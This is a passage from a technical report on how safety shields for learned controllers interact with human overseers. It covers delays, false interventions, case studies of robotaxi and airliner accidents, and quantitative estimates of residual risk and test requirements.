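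The usual remedy is to give the shield a different kind of sensor and separate software. Designers must then decide what happens when the two sources disagree. If either one can trigger the brakes, an attacker needs to fool only one of them to stop the car, and ordinary sensor errors will also cause more false interventions.

Whether a person notices that the system has wrong or missing information depends on whether they have another source. A driver can see a stopped car that the software no longer detects, and at 75 metres they still have time to brake. Nobody can reliably judge the temperature of wax by eye. A remote operator who relies on the car's cameras may also not notice that someone has tampered with the picture.

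### The right command, too late

If the shield doesn't account for a brake lag of 0.3 seconds, the car hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s. A slow calculation has the same effect.

A shield's average computing time is a poor guide to the risk that it responds too late. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff (2023) found in *Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* that one of their methods was slowest when it searched for a safe replacement action and couldn't find one. This is also when a delay is most dangerous. Kim, Corsi and colleagues report that their shield cannot yet run in real time.

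In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) avoid the delay by always keeping a verified emergency stop ready. While a robot arm carries out one short step, the software plans the next step and a stop to follow it. If it can't verify both as safe, the arm carries out the stop verified one step earlier.

This solves the problem of slow computation but can't make up for a mechanical lag that the model omits. The basic version assumes that the arm follows its planned path exactly, that measurement errors stay within a known limit, and that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s, a figure from a safety standard. If the arm needs half a second to stop, the shield allows for a hand moving up to 1 metre in that time, but a hand thrown out in a fall at 3 m/s would cover 1.5 metres.

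Delays also make other failures worse. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a hypothetical robot that loses track of a hidden obstacle and plans a path through it. Once the robot can correct the mistake, a delay in carrying out commands may leave it too little room to stop.

Software can detect an extra 0.3 seconds of brake lag that no driver would notice in normal traffic. It can record when it issues each command and when the car responds, and warn the operator or lower the speed limit if the gap grows. This check would have to run during everyday braking, because a warning in an emergency would come too late.

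### Harm caused by the shield

A shield that works from incomplete information has to trade missed hazards against false interventions. When Mootz and colleagues lowered the permitted miss rate from 2 to 0.2 per cent, the share of safe actions refused rose from 16 to 28 per cent for the filter with the separate network, and from 30 to 67 per cent for the world model trained without safety labels.

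Mootz and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the share of safe actions a filter must refuse in order to block every recorded hazard. Suppose a filter has to treat ten recorded situations alike, and a certain action is safe in nine of them and dangerous in the tenth. To block the dangerous one, it must block all ten. The limit is therefore the share of safe actions that fall into such mixed groups. When Mootz and colleagues sorted their data into groups, this share was at least 94 per cent for both world models and about 45 per cent for the separate network. The filters in the table refused a smaller share because they could make finer distinctions and were allowed some misses. A stricter threshold lets fewer hazards through but refuses more safe actions, while better information reduces both errors.

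Abrupt corrections can also do harm. Thumm, Pelat and Althoff note that sudden braking and high torques can be uncomfortable for people and hard on the machine. A control barrier function makes corrections smoother, and *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) applies the idea to learned filters that work from raw sensor data. Each correction's size then depends on a learned estimate of the safety margin, so an error in the estimate makes the correction too weak or too strong.

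The fallback itself may be dangerous in some situations. Suppose a lorry is following the example car 10 metres behind, also at 20 m/s, when the shield mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes fully. The car stops in 25 metres, so the lorry has 35 metres in which to stop. If the lorry can brake at only 5 m/s², it needs 40 metres and hits the car however fast its driver responds. If the car had braked at 4 m/s² instead, the lorry would have had 60 metres, and its driver could have taken up to a second to respond. However, gentler braking has to start about 52 metres from an obstacle, and a shield that intervenes that early will do so unnecessarily more often. The shield could take the traffic behind into account, but it would then need rear sensors and a rule for choosing between two collisions.

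Thumm, Pelat and Althoff tested a shield in a simulated task where a robot had to press the right button and avoid the wrong ones. The right button could become a wrong one as soon as the robot touched it, so stopping there was not safe. They left buttons out of the shield's rules. The shield prevented every collision, but the robot still pressed wrong buttons.

Designers can also try to make the fallback rarer. Penalising the agent for each use is simple but hard to tune. In one of Thumm, Pelat and Althoff's tests, a penalty of 0.01 had no effect, while with a penalty of 0.1 the agent avoided the shield above all else and performed much worse. They had more success when the software checked, before each action, whether the robot could complete it and then stop safely. If not, the software tries random alternatives or looks for a safe position near the intended one.

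In a simulation of a robot arm working near a person, this cut emergency stops from 2.5 per cent of the agent's steps to about 0.25 per cent, with little or no loss of performance. Random alternatives worked less well in the simulated obstacle courses, where the software often failed to find a safe one. There, the shield also received the exact position of every obstacle, which a real robot wouldn't have. Making emergency stops rarer also doesn't make each one less dangerous, for example when a vehicle stops in front of a lorry.

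The driver feels a needless emergency stop at once but has little time to correct it. After 0.87 seconds of full braking, the car has slowed from 20 m/s to 13 m/s. A driver who already knew about the lorry could press the accelerator sooner, if the authority order lets them overrule the shield. Once the car has stopped, a passenger or remote operator has more time to decide whether it is safe to move, but the car blocks a live lane until they do.

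## How have systems with automatic and human safeguards failed in use?

Public evidence on how automatic and human safeguards fail together comes mostly from machines that are not known to use shielded reinforcement learning. The airliners in the best-known accidents had no learned agent. Driverless taxis use machine learning, but their makers have not published enough to show whether a shield checks a learned policy. Both kinds of vehicle combine an automatic safeguard with a person who can advise or overrule it, so their accidents are better evidence about how the two safeguards interact than about how a learned policy behaves.

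### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026 an empty driverless car run by the robotaxi company Waymo met a school bus picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had both stop arms out, and Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents in the United States, has reconstructed the events from video. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, gives this order:

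1. The Waymo car stopped, the first vehicle to do so. Three other cars then passed the bus.
2. The Waymo car sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
3. Another car passed the bus, and the agent answered "No".
4. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. A car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. This was a wrong release, because the automatic system had correctly stopped the car and a human agent's answer set it moving again. As of March 2026, the NTSB had not determined a probable cause or explained why the agent gave that answer.

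*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, found that all seven, including Waymo, claim their vehicles can reject bad advice. Markey's staff think the Austin case casts doubt on this claim, but the two may be compatible. Waymo's letter says its system refuses suggested paths that are unsafe in current conditions, so it can reject a path that would hit a cyclist. In Austin, the agent didn't suggest a path but wrongly told the car that the bus had no active signals. Once the car accepted this, driving past the bus broke no rule. A shield that checks only actions can't catch a false premise that a person has given it.

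Markey's staff also ask whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. A missing US licence seems unlikely to explain the agent's answer, because Waymo's agents with only foreign licences work in the Philippines and this one was in Michigan. A slow connection also seems unlikely, because the typical one-way delay to Waymo's American centres is about 150 milliseconds and the stop arms were still out when the car moved off.

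The case applies well to any shield whose rule depends on a classification that a person can change. Designers could require more evidence to lift a restriction than to keep it, for instance by asking a second agent. Asking a second agent would help less than it seems to if both agents look at the same unclear picture, and it would double the number of questions.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a software fault that, like human error, led the company's cars to pass school buses. The cars had a rule against getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. In the autumn of 2025, a software release changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were blocking it and drove on to get out of its way, so the rule against blocking the bus overrode the rule to stop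 for it.

Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this fault. It pointed out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. But the law makes drivers wait because a child may step out from in front of the bus too late for anyone to avoid hitting them. At 35 mph, the limit on that Austin street, the example car would need about 15 metres to stop.

Waymo finished updating the software on 17 November 2025, so the wrong answer in January came after the fix and had a different cause. The Reuters story *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the violations known to the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, also came after the fix. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 cars to find out why. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the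 Software Fix* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding of fault, that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, and that Waymo reports no citations since March. The number of later cases that involved a remote agent is not public.

The Austin school district had asked Waymo to take a simpler measure, keeping its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the cars obeyed the law, but Waymo refused (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*).

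### Both safeguards missing in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 19 m/s, with an operator behind the wheel. The NTSB's final report, from 2019, sets out the last seconds:

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The car's radar detects Herzberg. The software goes on to classify her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. |
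| 1.2 s | The software recognises that a collision is imminent and begins a one-second pause before braking. |
| 0.2 s | The pause ends. The software sounds a warning and starts to slow the car gently. |
| 0.02 s | The operator takes the steering wheel. |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier movement data, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had added the one-second pause to prevent braking for false alarms. The software also did not brake hard if braking could no longer prevent a collision, even though hard braking would have made the impact less severe. Full braking at the example car's 8 m/s², starting 1.2 seconds before impact, would have removed most of the speed.

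Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies. But the operator had been looking down at a phone for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and the warning came far too late for anyone to respond. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one.

The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking as a third safeguard, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving so that the two systems would not interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system on. The simulated car avoided Herzberg in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

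The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and cited Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The immediate failures of the software and the operator were separate, but the same weak management had allowed both. The case applies directly to decisions about a shield's false interventions. Uber suppressed emergency braking to eliminate false interventions, which made sense only if the operator was attentive, but it did too little to keep the operator attentive.

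### A fallback that dragged a pedestrian

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked hard but struck her and stopped. It was designed to pull over after some collisions, and it began to do so with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

In its recall report the following month, Cruise explained that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Pulling out of traffic is sensible after a scrape on the door, but with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still. The fallback worked as specified but relied on a wrong estimate of the state. Nobody was aboard to stop the car, and moving 6 metres takes only a few seconds, so a remote worker had almost no chance to understand the scene and intervene. Cruise changed the software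 in 950 cars so that they would stay still after such a collision.

This applies to learned controllers with few changes, since any fallback depends on the shield's estimate of the situation, and a collision can make that estimate worse. Designers could make the car wait after a collision until a person has confirmed that it can move safely, but the car would then be stopped in a live lane, perhaps for minutes. According to its letter to Markey, Waymo alerts a remote worker to confirm a collision, but designs the car to pull over with or without the confirmation. Pulling over is safe only if the car can reliably detect a person underneath it.

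### Safeguards that acted against the pilots

In two accidents with the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system used false data to push the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it. The system, called MCAS, was meant to make the aircraft handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. It moved the horizontal tail, which sets the aircraft's balance in pitch, and it relied on a single sensor for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high, MCAS worked like this:

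1. It tilted the tail by up to 2.5 degrees over about nine seconds, which pushed the nose down.
2. The pilot could interrupt it and tilt the tail back with an electric switch on the control column.
3. Five seconds after the pilot released the switch, MCAS started again if the sensor still read too high.

Pulling back on the column stopped some other automatic tail movements on the 737, but it did not stop MCAS. The crew had to turn MCAS off with two cutout switches between the seats. Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals before the first accident.

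Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, had a similar fault in October 2008, though its crew recovered. One of the aircraft's three air data units sent brief, false spikes in its data. The flight computers compared several sources to filter out such errors, but the filter failed for spikes that came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers wrongly detected an approaching stall and twice pushed the nose down.

| Flight | The fault | What the crew could do | Outcome |
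|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air 43, 28 October 2018 | Sensor reads too high throughout | Use the cutout switches, with a third pilot in the cockpit, and adjust the tail by hand | Landed safely |
| Lion Air 610, the next day | Same aircraft, same fault | Counter MCAS with the electric switch more than 20 times, without using the cutout | 189 people died |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | Sensor reads far too high soon after take-off | Use the cutout, but then fail to move the tail by hand at high speed | 157 people died |
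| Qantas 72, 7 October 2008 | Brief spikes at 37,000 feet | Pull back on the stick, at first without effect | Landed safely, more than 100 people injured |

The two Lion Air crews flew the same aircraft one day apart and had the same override available. The first crew found it, possibly with help from a third pilot, who had no controls to operate and so had more time to think. The second crew faced a fault that kept returning. The bad sensor that set off the automatic system also caused false stall and airspeed warnings, which made it harder for the pilots to work out what was wrong.

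The Ethiopian crew did find the override, but its cutout switches disabled both MCAS and the electric motor that the pilots needed to undo what MCAS had already done. The aircraft was flying so fast that air pressure on the tail kept them from moving it back with the hand wheel. They appear from the flight data to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An override can therefore work as designed and still leave the machine in a state from which the person can't recover.

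On the Qantas flight, the captain pulled back at once, and the aircraft responded after a moment because each false command was brief. It lost 650 feet in the first dive but had plenty of height to lose, whereas both 737s were still close to the ground. Many of the injured were not wearing seat belts.

These cases apply only partly to reinforcement learning shields, because the automatic systems acted on pilots' flying and MCAS was not designed as a shield. They are still relevant to where a shield gets its data and how a person can switch it off. Boeing's revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event, and can never push harder than the pilots can pull. The Qantas case shows that extra sensors are not enough if the software that compares them has a flaw.

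### More questions than people could answer

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first ask a remote agent to confirm that they may go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent requests faster than the agents could answer them.

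Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help, though some were due to ordinary congestion. Over 96 per cent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and staff had to fetch the car in the rest. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, misreports the stops as nearly 1,600 stalled cars, about twice as many as Waymo had in the area. The number of questions rose sharply at about 5 pm, and Waymo suspended its service at 5:55 pm.

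A queue like this can form suddenly. Waymo, which has over 3,000 cars, told Markey that it has about 70 agents on duty at a time. If each agent can answer any question and takes 30 seconds to do so, together they can handle 140 questions a minute. At 130 questions a minute, most cars get a quick answer. At 160, an increase of less than a quarter, the backlog grows by 20 every minute, and after 15 minutes a new question has to wait more than two minutes. The real number of questions is unknown because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars need help.

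Each car's fallback was to wait, which is reasonable for one car at one junction. But hundreds of cars waiting at once blocked the streets, and sometimes each other, so a shield that is safe for each machine can be unsafe for a fleet. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that agents may have to free particular robotaxis before others can move, which is difficult if they treat every car as a separate case.

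*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes and that another blocked a fire engine on its way to a working fire. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on a call, mostly on hold. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday, and believes the true number was higher.

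The hotline was meant to help when a car could not move by itself, but it was overloaded too. This was a clear common-cause failure, because the power cut removed the signals that the cars relied on, multiplied the questions for the agents, and gave the fire service and dispatchers far more work than usual. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), called it an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Earlier, on 8 June 2025, dispatchers had called the hotline five times without an effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

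The lesson about queues applies to any fleet in which people answer machines' requests, whether or not the machines learn. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in questions about traffic lights that have lost power, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This shortens queues but makes each car depend more on its own reading of the junction. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some junctions. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its cars in November 2026 because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, and that it had no remedy yet. The other recall concerned cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. For now, Waymo's remedy is to keep its cars off freeways, so that neither the software nor an agent has to recognise a closed lane.

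### Crashes under remote control

Tesla gives its remote staff more control than Waymo does. Tesla's letter to Markey says its staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 mph. The software also limits acceleration and checks the connection quality first.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) lists three crashes in which a remote operator was driving:

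- In July 2025, in Austin, a car would not move forward. The operator drove it up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph.
- In January 2026, also in Austin, an operator who had taken over to help with navigation drove into a construction barricade at 9 mph.
- In May 2026, in Houston, an operator was getting a car out of a dead-end street and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph.

Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that a safety monitor was aboard in both Austin crashes. Neither account explains whether the monitor could have seen the obstacle or stopped the car in time.

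All three crashes happened below 10 mph. A speed limit is a very simple shield. It can't detect a fence, but a car at 9 mph has about a twenty-fifth of the kinetic energy it has at 20 m/s (about 45 mph). If Tesla had kept a collision check running while the operator drove, the fence and the barricade might have triggered it. But if that check was why the car had stopped in the first place, it might also have prevented the operator from moving the car.

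Crash reports leave out remote interventions that went well, so Electrek's remark that every intervention in them ended in a collision doesn't show how often interventions fail. Tesla does not publish the total number of interventions, so three crashes could mean a high crash rate or a very low one. For a learned agent, these cases are most relevant when the person taking over can see only what the cameras show.

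Advice and remote driving fail in different ways. A remote driver can misjudge a distance or react late, and the damage depends on speed. An adviser avoids these driving errors because the car drives itself, but one piece of wrong advice can remove a restriction and let the car drive competently towards the wrong place.

### Which layer failed first

| Case | Failed first | Why the other layer did not help | Did one cause defeat both? |
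|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Austin school bus | Human: wrong answer | Car accepted the answer as a fact | Unknown; agent may have seen an unclear picture |
| Uber, Tempe | Automatic: misclassification, then suppressed braking | Operator was looking at a phone | Only indirectly, through weak management |
| Cruise, San Francisco | Automatic: misread collision, harmful fallback | Nobody aboard, and only seconds to act remotely | No |
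| Boeing 737 MAX accidents | Automatic: trusted one false sensor | Crews did not find the override or could not undo the damage | Largely; the same sensor caused misleading warnings |
| Qantas 72 | Automatic: flawed filtering of false data | Captain's first input had no effect, then the crew recovered | Briefly |
| Waymo, San Francisco blackout | Automatic: cars could not proceed without confirmation | Agents had too many questions | Yes, the power cut |
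| Tesla, remote driving | Automatic: car stuck or in need of guidance | Operator hit an obstacle; speed limit only reduced the damage | Unknown |

Which failure came first depends on where one starts. In Austin, the car sent a human agent a query about a bus with flashing lights and two extended stop arms, so one could argue that the car's uncertainty was the first failure and the agent's answer the second. No person was involved in the decision when the fault behind the recall sent cars past school buses in 2025.

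The blackout was the only case in which a single outside event disabled both safeguards at once. More often, the automatic safeguard's failure left people with a harder task than the designers had planned for. Uber's software left its operator a fifth of a second to respond, and MCAS left the Ethiopian crew with a tail stabilizer they could not move. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal this problem, because a person who handles an ordinary takeover well may still fail in the situation the automatic system leaves them in.

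## How can the remaining risk be estimated?

The simplest estimate of residual risk multiplies how often the agent gets into danger by how often each safeguard fails to get it out:

R = H × s × p.

H is the number of hazards per hour, where a hazard is a situation in which the agent's own commands would cause an accident if nothing intervened. The shield misses a fraction s of these hazards, and the person fails to prevent an accident in a fraction p of those it misses. R is the resulting number of accidents per hour.

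Suppose the agent creates a hazard every 100 hours, the shield misses 1 per cent of them, and the person misses 10 per cent of those. Then

R = 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

or one accident in 100,000 hours. These numbers, like the others in this worked example, are illustrative and don't describe a real machine.

In the formula, p is the share of hazards people miss among those that get past the shield, once they have grown used to a shield that works. An experiment without a shield can easily give the wrong value for p because it measures how often people miss hazards in general, and the hazards that get past the shield may be harder to see.

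Even so, inattention alone can't cancel the benefit of this shield. With only the person, the rate would be 0.01 × 0.1 = 1 × 10⁻³ per hour. With the shield and a person who never reacts, it is 1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times lower.

### A cause that defeats both safeguards

Some of the shield's misses have causes that also blind the person, such as fog. Reliability engineers describe this with a common-cause factor, often written β, which is the share of one safeguard's failures that also defeat the other. The person misses all of that share and a fraction p of the rest, so the estimate becomes

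R = H × s × [β + (1 − β)p].

If β is 10 per cent, the bracketed term is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, and the rate rises from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

A shared cause also limits how much training can reduce the risk. If better training cut p from 10 to 1 per cent, the simple estimate would fall to a tenth of its value. With β at 10 per cent, the rate falls only from 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.09 × 10⁻⁵, because training does not help a driver see through fog.

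Averages can hide a shared cause. In the table below, both safeguards do worse in fog, and the averages match the simple example.

| Conditions | Share of hazards | Shield misses | Person misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Fog | 10% | 8.2% | 55% |
| Average | | 1% | 10% |

Multiplying the averages gives 1 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour again. But if the safeguards fail independently within each kind of weather, the correct rate is

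0.01 × (0.9 × 0.002 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.082 × 0.55) = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour,

and nearly all of it comes from fog. An estimate should therefore treat each condition that affects both safeguards separately. If fog dominates the total, keeping the machine off the road in fog may reduce the risk more than improving either safeguard.

HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises engineers at chemical plants to look for common causes of failure in shared power supplies, wiring routes, rooms and maintenance procedures, as well as in shared components. Its remedies include physical separation and equipment that uses different technology, software or manufacturers. For a remote operator, the list of things to check would include the cameras and the network connection.

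### Accidents that the safeguards cause

The estimate so far leaves out accidents caused by overruling the shield. In the example, the shield correctly blocks 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099 hazards per hour. If the person wrongly overrules 0.1 per cent of these blocks, and each leads to an accident, that adds 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour. Without any shared cause, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, twice the simple estimate.

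A better shield doesn't reduce this part of the risk, because the person can overrule even a perfect shield. If the person wrongly released 10 per cent of correct blocks, the rate would return to 1 × 10⁻³ per hour, the same as with no shield. The wrong-release rate therefore deserves as much attention as the shield's own miss rate, particularly if people have learned from false interventions to overrule the shield.

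The shield can also cause an accident by intervening when there is no danger, as when it brakes for a shadow with a lorry close behind. The rate of such accidents is F × q × u, where F is the number of false interventions per hour, q is the fraction that would cause an accident if they ran their course, and u is the fraction of those that the person can't stop in time. The full estimate is

R = H × s × [β + (1 − β)p] + H × (1 − s) × w + F × q × u,

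where w is the fraction of correct blocks that the person wrongly releases.

| Source of accidents | Illustrative values | Accidents per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Both safeguards miss the hazard | H = 0.01, s = 0.01, β = 0.1, p = 0.1 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Person wrongly releases a correct block | w = 0.001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Harmful intervention that the person can't stop | F = 0.001, q = 0.01, u = 0.9 | 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
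| Total | | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is nearly four times the simple estimate, and half of it comes from accidents that the simple estimate doesn't count.

Suppose a stricter threshold halves the shield's misses but triples its false interventions. Accidents that both safeguards miss fall to 0.95 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, but harmful interventions rise to 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the total of all three rates rises to about 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The stricter shield could still be the better choice if being hit from behind by a braking lorry does less harm than driving into a stopped car at full speed. When tuning the shield, designers should therefore keep the three rates separate and weight each by the harm those events cause.

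The order of authority determines which of these terms matters most. If the shield always prevails, w is zero and u is close to 1, while letting the person overrule it may lower u but makes w greater than zero. With these numbers, preventing the person from overruling the shield would remove 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ from the estimated risk and add only 0.1 × 10⁻⁵, because the person could rarely stop a harmful intervention. For a slow machine with a u of 0.1 and more frequent false interventions, the same change could increase the risk.

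### How much credit a person can get

Process engineers have made this kind of calculation for chemical plants for decades. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) describes their method, layer of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong, reduce that frequency for each layer of protection, and compare the result with a target. They credit a layer only if it can prevent the accident by itself, is independent of the other layers, and has documents to prove both.

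For equipment that can break down without anyone noticing, Chambers gives the average probability that it fails when needed as

failure rate × (time between tests) / 2.

The formula divides by 2 because a breakdown happens, on average, halfway between two tests. If a shield's sensor fails unnoticed once in 1,000 hours and engineers test it every 20 hours, the sensor is not working 1 per cent of the time. Testing it every two hours would cut that to 0.1 per cent. The formula covers only breakdowns. A shield that hasn't broken down can still misclassify a situation, and more frequent testing won't prevent that.

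People are harder to test in this way. Chambers points out that it is hard to establish whether operators remain as reliable as the original estimate assumed. HSE therefore typically assumes that an operator fails to act correctly one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. A failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable, but only with exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, followed by continued monitoring.

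The regulator also asks for more evidence when the claimed risk reduction is larger. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, an alarm and a human response that together cut the risk by a factor of up to ten need special management, including documentation, training and testing. If the claimed factor is above ten, they count as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic shutdowns. IEC 61511, the standard for those systems, then covers the sensor, the alarm, the operator and whatever the operator uses to stop the process.

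Practice varies more than the guidance suggests. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection (IPL)* reports that some safety practitioners give the operator's response no credit, while others claim it reduces risk by a factor of more than ten. For the same example machine, the estimated accident rate would be 1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour under the first practice and less than 1 × 10⁻⁵ under the second.

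Chambers lists three situations in which HSE would refuse separate credit for a person:

- The person relies on the control system's own sensor and alarm.
- The person acts through equipment that belongs to another layer.
- The person has other demands on their time.

A driver looking through the windscreen passes the first test but may fail the second, because the pedal and the shield control largely the same brakes. A remote operator who watches through the car's cameras and responds to requests from many cars could fail all three. Under these rules, the estimate for a remotely supervised car should use p = 1 unless its maker can show otherwise.

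The risk reduction credited to the shield would also be limited. Chambers notes that under IEC 61511, an ordinary control system, one not built to the standard for safety systems, can be credited with a risk reduction factor of less than ten. A shield running as an ordinary program on the agent's computer resembles such a system. With a factor of ten each for the shield and the person, the simple estimate would be 1 × 10⁻⁴ per hour.

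These rules don't govern cars or aircraft, and the human failure rates don't transfer directly because a plant operator often has minutes to respond to an alarm. A driver with two seconds to respond will probably fail more than one time in ten, while a person with plenty of time to stop a slow robot may do much better.

### Small risks over many steps

If each step carries an independent probability x of an accident, the probability of at least one accident in n steps is

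1 − (1 − x)ⁿ.

For x = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. A machine that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in 100 seconds.

The figure of 63 per cent is correct only if steps fail independently. Suppose the danger comes from a software fault that affects one run in 1,000 and makes every step of that run unsafe. Each step still has a 0.001 chance of being unsafe, but the risk for the whole run is also only 0.001. If nobody knows how the failures are related, we can conclude from the risk per step only that the risk for the run is between 0.1 and 100 per cent. Directly estimating accidents per hour avoids this problem.

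If the accident rate R is constant, the chance of at least one accident in T hours is 1 − e^(−RT). A car that drives for 10,000 hours has about a 10 per cent chance of an accident at 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and about 32 per cent at 3.8 × 10⁻⁵. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, drives a total of 10,000 hours a day. It would have an accident every ten days on average at the lower rate, and every two or three days at the higher rate.

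### What to test

Each number in the estimate requires a different test. Most of these numbers would come from the four-way comparison missing from recent studies, run on a closed track or in a simulator where an accident does no harm.

| Test | What it measures | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | Hazards per hour without a shield | Hazards per hour with the shield running |
| Agent and shield | Shield misses and false interventions | Whether a person would catch the misses |
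| Agent and person | How often people miss hazards in general | How often they miss what the shield misses |
| Agent, shield and person | Wrong releases and the person's misses behind the shield | Which safeguard deserves the credit |

Some trials have to run without the shield to check for shield dependence. These trials also measure the added danger if a fault or an override removes the shield but leaves the agent in control. Engineers should also record what the agent proposes while the shield is on, since H in the formula refers to that situation.

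Waiting for the shield to miss a hazard would take too long, because at one hazard per 100 hours and a miss rate of 1 per cent, it would miss one every 10,000 hours on average. Engineers can instead use fault injection, which means causing a fault on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. They might delete a stopped car from the shield's data, add 0.3 seconds of brake lag, or make the shield brake for an obstacle that isn't there. False braking tests whether the person can stop a harmful intervention, and mixing it with real hazards shows how often they override a correct one.

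Fault injection can overestimate how well a person catches the shield's failures. If engineers delete a stopped car from the shield's data on a sunny day, the driver can still see it clearly. The test then measures p but sets β to zero. To measure the shared causes, engineers have to run some trials with fog, glare or a degraded video picture that affects both the shield and the person.

The rarity of shield misses is the hardest condition to reproduce. An experiment cannot make each driver wait 10,000 hours for a miss, but it can come closer by giving each person hours of uneventful driving and then a single surprise. If about 10 per cent of drivers miss the surprise, estimating that rate to within 3 percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, would take about 384 people. If each drove for five hours first, the experiment would need 1,920 hours of driving for one estimate. Five hours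 is still much less than the months in which a real driver might learn to trust the shield.

### How many hours are enough

A direct test of the whole system simply runs it and counts accidents. If the true rate is R, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−RT). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent when R equals 1 × 10⁻⁵. That requires

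T = ln(20) / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 300,000 hours

without a single accident. A hundred test cars driving ten hours a day would need 300 days. If one accident occurs, the requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

A system that only just meets the target will almost certainly fail this test, because at 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour it should average three accidents in 300,000 hours. Even a system ten times safer has a 26 per cent chance of at least one accident. The result applies only to the version tested, so if the developers retrain the policy halfway through, the earlier hours count only to the extent that the new policy behaves like the old one.

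Testing the parts separately needs far less time. Consider the simple estimate, with one hazard per 100 hours, 1 per cent and 10 per cent as the upper limits. To support each limit with 95 per cent confidence, engineers would need:

- 300 hours of driving in which the agent creates no hazard;
- 299 staged hazards, all of which the shield catches;
- 29 staged shield misses, all of which the person catches.

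The three results together give at least 85 per cent confidence that all the limits hold. Raising this to 95 per cent requires about 410 hours, 410 hazards and 39 shield misses.

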